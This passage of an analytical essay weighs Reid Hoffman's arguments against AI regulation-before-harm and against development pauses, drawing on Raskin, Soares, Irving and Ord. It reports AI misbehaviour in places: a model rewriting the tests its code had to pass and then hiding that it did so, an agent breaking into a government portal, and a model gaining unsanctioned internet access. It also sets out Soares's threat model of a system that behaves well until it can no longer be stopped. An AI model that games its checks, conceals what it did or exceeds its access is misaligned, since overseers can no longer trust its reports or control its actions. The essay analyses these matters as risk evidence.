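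Raskin replied that only the companies could know whether this was true, and that they had good reason not to find out, because studying the harm their products do creates evidence for people who might sue them. He said this was why technology firms had dismantled many of their user safety teams. Raskin disclosed that he and his colleagues had been expert witnesses in suicide lawsuits against OpenAI and Character.AI, which makes chatbot companions. He was therefore not a neutral observer, but his point about incentives doesn't depend on who wins those cases.

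Hoffman answered, "This is a place where we 1000% agree." He proposed a list of questions that companies must answer, at first perhaps only to the government. When Finger later asked what regulation he would introduce immediately, he put this first and said that auditors should check the answers, some of which could stay confidential. Raskin added that the companies shouldn't frame the questions, because small changes in a statistic can make a problem look large or small. He also said that outside researchers should have access.

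Hoffman agrees with the proposal only in passing, but it matters to his case. His guess about suicides could be right, but nobody can tell without the data, and a company can't correct a harm it has chosen not to measure. Requiring companies to answer would provide the information that iterative deployment needs. The requirement would have to come before anyone knew how much harm there was, because its purpose is to find out.

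Children were Hoffman's second priority. He said that they need protection until they can make well-considered decisions, and that both social media and AI companies had mishandled the issue. He would require products to send reports to parents, reasoning that most parents care about their child in a way that a private company doesn't. He also thought companies could identify users under 18 fairly easily if society accepted about 98 percent accuracy. Raskin wanted strict limits on AI companions for children when the companies that make them profit from keeping children engaged. Reports to parents wouldn't change that incentive, and they would do little for children whose parents didn't read them.

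### Rules made after use

Kirkus's review of *Superagency* counted iterative development and risk tolerance among the book's "industry-friendly" ideas, and accused Hoffman and Beato of trying to persuade readers that regulation is undemocratic and inhibits progress. The ideas do suit the industry, because if rules come only after observed harm, companies can sell their products in the meantime. The first people harmed then bear much of the burden of learning what can go wrong.

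Hoffman and Beato have reasons for this order that don't depend on anyone's profits. They think regulators can't design the future in advance, because society has to discover what a technology is for. Hoffman told the Council on Foreign Relations that rules should respond to "what's actually happening", since people can imagine a million things that might go wrong. He also expects every smartphone to have a medical assistant that is better than today's average general practitioner, and he counts the suffering of people who go without one as a harm of delay. This argument is strong for products with large and likely benefits, but weaker for a product like Khanmigo, since most pupils would have lost little by waiting for it.

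Hoffman and Beato write that no regulation can remove all risk, and that laws against robbery merely make a mugging less likely. Kirkus's more specific complaint is that robbery and language models are too different to compare. But even if the comparison is fair, it does little to support the book's case, because people still see the point of laws against robbery even though some robberies happen.

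According to Kirkus, the book also compares AI regulation to the licensing of doctors and lawyers. This comparison is an argument against waiting for harm, because a doctor has to qualify before treating the first patient. In the Raskin interview, Hoffman criticised an Illinois law that stops AI from acting as a therapist, and likened it to allowing only horses and buggies to protect existing licence holders. That is a reasonable objection to a ban, but it doesn't apply to making an AI therapist pass a test before it treats patients.

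## Extinction risk and the case against pauses

Doomers think a sufficiently capable AI would kill everyone, leaving nobody to fix its faults. Hoffman accepts that this could happen but thinks it unlikely, and he thinks calls for a pause make matters worse.

### The doomer argument

Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that spent years trying to work out how to give AI systems the right goals. He set out his argument in Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), a podcast interview with Spencer Greenberg. It has four steps:

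1. Companies grow AI systems instead of designing them. Engineers write the procedure by which enormous amounts of data shape a model, but they don't write the model that results, and they mostly can't read it. When ChatGPT flattered its users too much, there was no line of code for flattery that OpenAI could delete.
2. The systems therefore acquire drives that nobody chose. Evolution gave humans a taste for sugar and fat, which kept them healthy until they could invent Oreos. In the same way, a drive can produce good behaviour during training and something else once the system has more options.
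3. A system much smarter than people would pursue those drives at people's expense. More energy and more computers help with almost any goal, so it would keep building until it left no room for humans. It wouldn't need to hate anyone, any more than builders hate the ants under a skyscraper.
4. Nobody gets a second attempt. While people could still stop it, such a system would have good reason to behave well.

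Soares concludes that building superintelligence with anything like today's methods would be "a death sentence". He complains that people misunderstand this as a claim about a tiny chance of an enormous loss.

There is decent evidence for the first two steps. Soares describes how Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes rewrote the tests its programs were supposed to pass. When a user objected, it apologised and then did the same thing less visibly. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, is less pessimistic than Soares, but he gave Tom Reed of the 80,000 Hours podcast a similar example. His team at DeepMind had trained a model to answer factual questions without saying racist things, but when they then taught it to write poetry, it readily wrote racist poems.

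The last two steps concern systems that don't exist yet, so the evidence for them is more indirect. Hoffman gave his best reply in Clearer Thinking's *Is AI development moving too fast or not fast enough?* (2023), where he told Greenberg that larger models had so far been easier to align with human wishes. He called this "a little bit better than a hypothesis, a little bit worse than a proof".

Soares thinks the trend proves very little. If a country tested a would-be dictator by letting him run a village for a week, he would behave well whether he was benevolent or wanted control of the army. Likewise, a model that cares about people and a model with strange drives would both learn to be helpful in training.

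That seems right about ordinary helpfulness. But Soares also treats strange behaviour as evidence for his view, so if such behaviour became rarer in situations nobody had trained for, he should count that somewhat against his view. The OpenAI agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal showed that strange behaviour hasn't disappeared. Irving himself thinks that the companies' safety plans might work, but that all the evidence comes from models that are still worse than humans in important ways.

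### Above zero

In his November 2025 conversation with Raskin, as transcribed by the Center for Humane Technology, Hoffman put the chance of the existential threat Raskin described at "above zero". He gave no figure of his own, but he rejected a 60 percent chance of extinction, which he attributed to Geoffrey Hinton, and said he would believe odds like that only about a massive asteroid on a direct course for Earth.

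Rejecting the 60 percent estimate as absurd does not answer Hinton's minimum of 10 percent. According to Soares, Hinton gives world leaders that minimum but has said that his personal estimate is nearer 50 percent, which he lowers partly out of respect for colleagues who disagree.

Hoffman came closer to giving one in 2023, when Greenberg asked whether he would board a plane with a 10 percent chance of crashing. He didn't dispute the figure there, but said that some people would build AI whatever the odds, so the people who worry about safety should get there first. Elsewhere in the interview, he warned that humans believe compelling stories, such as the one about the angry volcano god, and listed other ways AI could develop. Current techniques might reach a limit, produce "savants" that are brilliant at some tasks and poor at others, or lead to an AI that sees itself as one of the human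 pack.

This is a fair objection to Soares's confidence, but it's a poor argument for a probability near zero, because a long list of possible outcomes is a reason to be uncertain about all of them, including the bad one. One of Hoffman's illustrations is also out of date. He said GPT-4 wrote no better code than strong human programmers, whereas Irving described the models of June 2026 as "incredibly good at software engineering".

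In the same interview, Hoffman said that physicists had warned Harry Truman of a 1 percent chance that the atomic bomb would melt the Earth's crust. The worry was actually about igniting the atmosphere, and physicists had largely ruled it out before the first test. But Hoffman added that he wouldn't have taken a 1 percent chance if he had believed it. By that standard, anyone who puts AI's risk at 1 percent or more has a strong reason not to build it, unless somebody else would build it anyway.

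Hoffman usually compares AI with something more familiar. When Liedtke (2025) asked him about Hinton in *Reid Hoffman says AI could ultimately benefit the human experience*, he said he compares many risks with the risk of driving to the airport and doesn't worry much about those that are no larger.

Hoffman's figure of 40,000 American road deaths a year works out to an annual risk of about one in 8,000 per resident. The risk is about one in 100 over a lifetime, and more like one in several million for a single trip to the airport. Even a one-in-8,000 chance of extinction would be alarming, because it equates to about a million expected deaths worldwide. Hoffman seems to see that extinction is different, because he went on to say that an existential risk calls for more effort in protecting people and steering.

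### Would AI lower the total risk?

Hoffman's third reply is that AI may protect humanity from other threats. In Masters of Scale's *Reid Hoffman confronts the AI critics*, recorded in 2023, he said AI can help with climate change and will be essential for saving people from future pandemics.

AI lowers the total risk only if it removes more risk than it adds. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord roughly estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, 1 in 10,000 from natural pandemics and 1 in 1,000 from climate change, or about 3.4 percent combined. He put the chance from AI with the wrong goals at 1 in 10.

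The table shows how much of that 3.4 percent AI would have to remove to offset the risk it adds. It sums the risks and ignores the small overlaps between them.

| Chance that AI causes the catastrophe | Share of pandemic and climate risk that AI must remove |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3% |
| 1% | 29% |
| 3.4% | All of it |
| 10% (Ord) | Nearly three times as much as exists |

By Ord's figures, AI makes humanity less safe even if it eliminates pandemics and climate change. Adding every other danger on his list, from nuclear war to unforeseen threats, brings the non-AI total to about 9 percent, still slightly less than the risk from AI. Ord warned that any of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low, so the gap between 9 and 10 means little. But Hoffman is comfortably right if the risk from AI is 0.1 percent, and very probably wrong if it is 10 percent. His argument can't show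 that the risk is low, because it works only for someone who already thinks it is.

The arithmetic supports Hoffman less when the alternative is a pause rather than never building AI. If pandemic and climate risk is spread evenly over the century, one year of it comes to about 0.034 percentage points. A one-year pause would give up at most that much protection, even if AI would otherwise have removed all of that risk immediately. To offset that loss, the pause would have to cut AI risk from 10 percent to 9.97 percent for someone who accepts Ord's estimate, or by a third for someone who thinks the risk is 0.1 percent.

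These sums leave out illness and poverty, which are Hoffman's main reasons for haste. But in the Masters of Scale interview he said that AI could already give useful medical advice and that regulation and liability kept companies from offering it. He told Raskin something similar in 2025, estimating that a medical assistant could be on every phone within months if the liability laws were right. A pause in training stronger models wouldn't delay that. Irving thinks people could keep finding new uses for the existing models for ten years, though he admits that stronger ones would do more.

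All this assumes that a pause would reduce the risk from AI at least a little. Hoffman thinks it would do the opposite.

### Only the conscientious stop

Finger and Hoffman discussed the October 2025 pause letter in the Reid Riffs of 5 November, and it came up again two weeks later with Raskin in Possible's *Our AI blindspot* (2025). Hoffman called pause letters "frankly dumb". He argued that a letter appealing to people's concern for humanity slows down only those who have that concern. Everyone else continues, so the people who share that concern least end up shaping the technology.

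He had used this argument since the first letter. In June 2023 he told Greenberg that he had presented it as "a simple syllogism" to friends who wanted a pause. *LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman dismisses calls to halt AI development as 'foolish'* (Prakash, 2023) reports that he told a London audience that September that a blanket six-month pause was "anti-humanist" and agreed that he was an "accelerationist". He also suspected that some signatories wanted everyone else to slow down so that they could speed up, according to TweakTown's *LinkedIn co-founder comes out against Elon Musk and his mentality towards AI*. Elon Musk signed the letter and launched his own AI company the same year, which is fairly good evidence for Hoffman's view of voluntary pauses.

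His best-known explanation for not signing is less relevant. When the Masters of Scale interviewer asked about the letter that Musk and Steve Wozniak had signed, Hoffman instead discussed a statement that ranked AI with other existential risks. He called it naive because AI also does so much good. That statement didn't call for a pause, and its signatories could agree with him that AI does so much good.

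The syllogism needs two more premises. The leading companies must be more careful than those behind them, and their lead must be small enough that a pause would lose it. Greenberg questioned the first by pointing out that the most worried people don't build AI. Hoffman answered that some of the loudest worriers do build it, often with "messiah complexes", and that he trusted developers who consulted others. By July 2026 many of those developers wanted a way to slow down. More than a thousand employees of the leading companies signed a public statement on pacing AI development. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* records that Amodei signed it and Anthropic endorsed it. If Hoffman trusts these people to lead, it's odd to ignore them when they ask for a way to slow down.

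Hoffman's syllogism also doesn't fully address the letters, which sought a government moratorium or a prohibition, not just voluntary restraint. His argument works against a voluntary pause, but to oppose a binding one he must also claim that nobody could enforce it. In Fortune (2025), he said that AI would get built unless large numbers of people across several industries and governments said no. The signatories were trying to bring about roughly that kind of refusal.

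### Could anyone make everyone stop?

Raskin declined to take a simple position for or against a pause. He wanted the benefits of AI, but said that companies imagined they could control the weapon they were racing towards and had not shown that they could. He called for a new way of coordinating in response. Hoffman replied that complete control was a "chimera", and that critics should accept the race and look for ways to improve the odds within it.

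Irving thinks coordination is less hopeless than it sounds. He told Reed that fewer than ten people could slow AI down if they agreed, including the heads of the laboratories and the leaders of a couple of countries. If he is right, the whole planet doesn't have to cooperate, but even a small group can fail to coordinate. A handful of monarchs and ministers could have prevented the First World War, and each had reasons not to go first. Irving says that none of the laboratory heads want to hear the argument.

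In Clearer Thinking's *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026), Malo Bourgon, who runs MIRI, described a sequence of steps that could let the United States and China trust each other. They could begin by agreeing not to release models with dangerous hacking abilities for anyone to download. Each side could check this easily, because such releases are public. The countries could then notify each other of large training runs and keep track of advanced chips. Later, inspectors could visit data centres, and the chips could report what kind of work they were doing. Bourgon also includes a right, borrowed from nuclear treaties, to demand an inspection of a suspicious site.

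The physical side of this is fairly promising. Soares points out that few factories can make the chips, and that the largest training runs use as much electricity as a small city. Bourgon says the weak point is making chips that an untrusted owner couldn't tamper with. Soares also expects hidden training to get easier as the technology improves. If a country cheated and diplomacy failed, he would have other states sabotage its project, using special forces if necessary. Doing that to a nuclear power could raise the risk of nuclear war, which is on Ord's list.

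A government could also begin by slowing its own country's companies. The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, proposed in July 2026 to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). It also thinks the US government could require American companies to slow down today with almost no preparation. Such a rule would bind careless American companies as well as careful ones, which answers half of Hoffman's objection. It wouldn't bind Chinese companies, whose best models are only months behind.

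### The pauses of autumn 2026

Two leading companies have tried something like the voluntary pause that Hoffman warned about. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. According to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

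On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. No particular incident prompted the delay. Smaller-scale research continues. The AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

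That estimate supports Hoffman's point that one conscientious company can stop for six weeks and hardly slow the field. But it weakens his claim that such pauses are dangerous, since a delay that barely changes when dangerous capabilities arrive probably gives careless developers little chance to get ahead. OpenAI's pause lasted twelve days, and the company is still among the leaders. A six-month halt could be different, and it's too early to say how much Anthropic's delay will set it back.

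OpenAI also used its pause to fix its containment, a benefit that the syllogism leaves out and that didn't depend on whether anybody else stopped. Hoffman treats a pause as a move in a race, but sometimes a company pauses just to fix its own systems.

### Has Hoffman changed his mind?

Four days before OpenAI's pause began, Hoffman (2026) wrote in *AI for All Americans* that there is "genuine existential risk" and that it is "genuinely complicated". He applauded Amodei's call to slow advances in the most powerful models, put independent evaluators inside the laboratories and coordinate government safety requirements. He also welcomed Altman's agreement, but complained that a deal on pace would still leave open how ordinary Americans would benefit.

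In the same essay he criticised both "extreme accelerationists" and "extreme decelerationists". He rejected a moratorium because it depended on unrealistic global cooperation and would shift power to "less accountable hands", including China's. He had made the same argument about companies in 2023.

On 7 December, Hoffman sounded closer to his earlier position. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Reid Hoffman predicts a 'cyber hurricane' next year* that he still didn't want anyone to slow down. Hoffman said people hope that slowing down will let them predict the future perfectly, but that it doesn't work. He expected a wave of AI-enabled cyberattacks in 2027 and proposed putting more computing power into defence.

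Hoffman told Masters of Scale in 2023 that AI "can be an existential risk", and he still says the risk is real. He also still opposes a moratorium. In 2023 he said development should go faster, but he now praises a proposal to slow the most powerful models.

Hoffman can reconcile most of this. Amodei's proposal includes government requirements, so it doesn't rely only on the conscientious, and the December remark is about slowing down to predict the future, not to repair a fault. But American rules on pace would leave China free to continue, which is his own objection to a moratorium. He could answer that America would keep its lead through a modest slowdown, but that depends on how long the slowdown lasts and how large the lead is, and he hasn't given a figure for either. He may also simply be following the heads of the laboratories, two of which he has invested in, now that they have begun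 asking to slow down.
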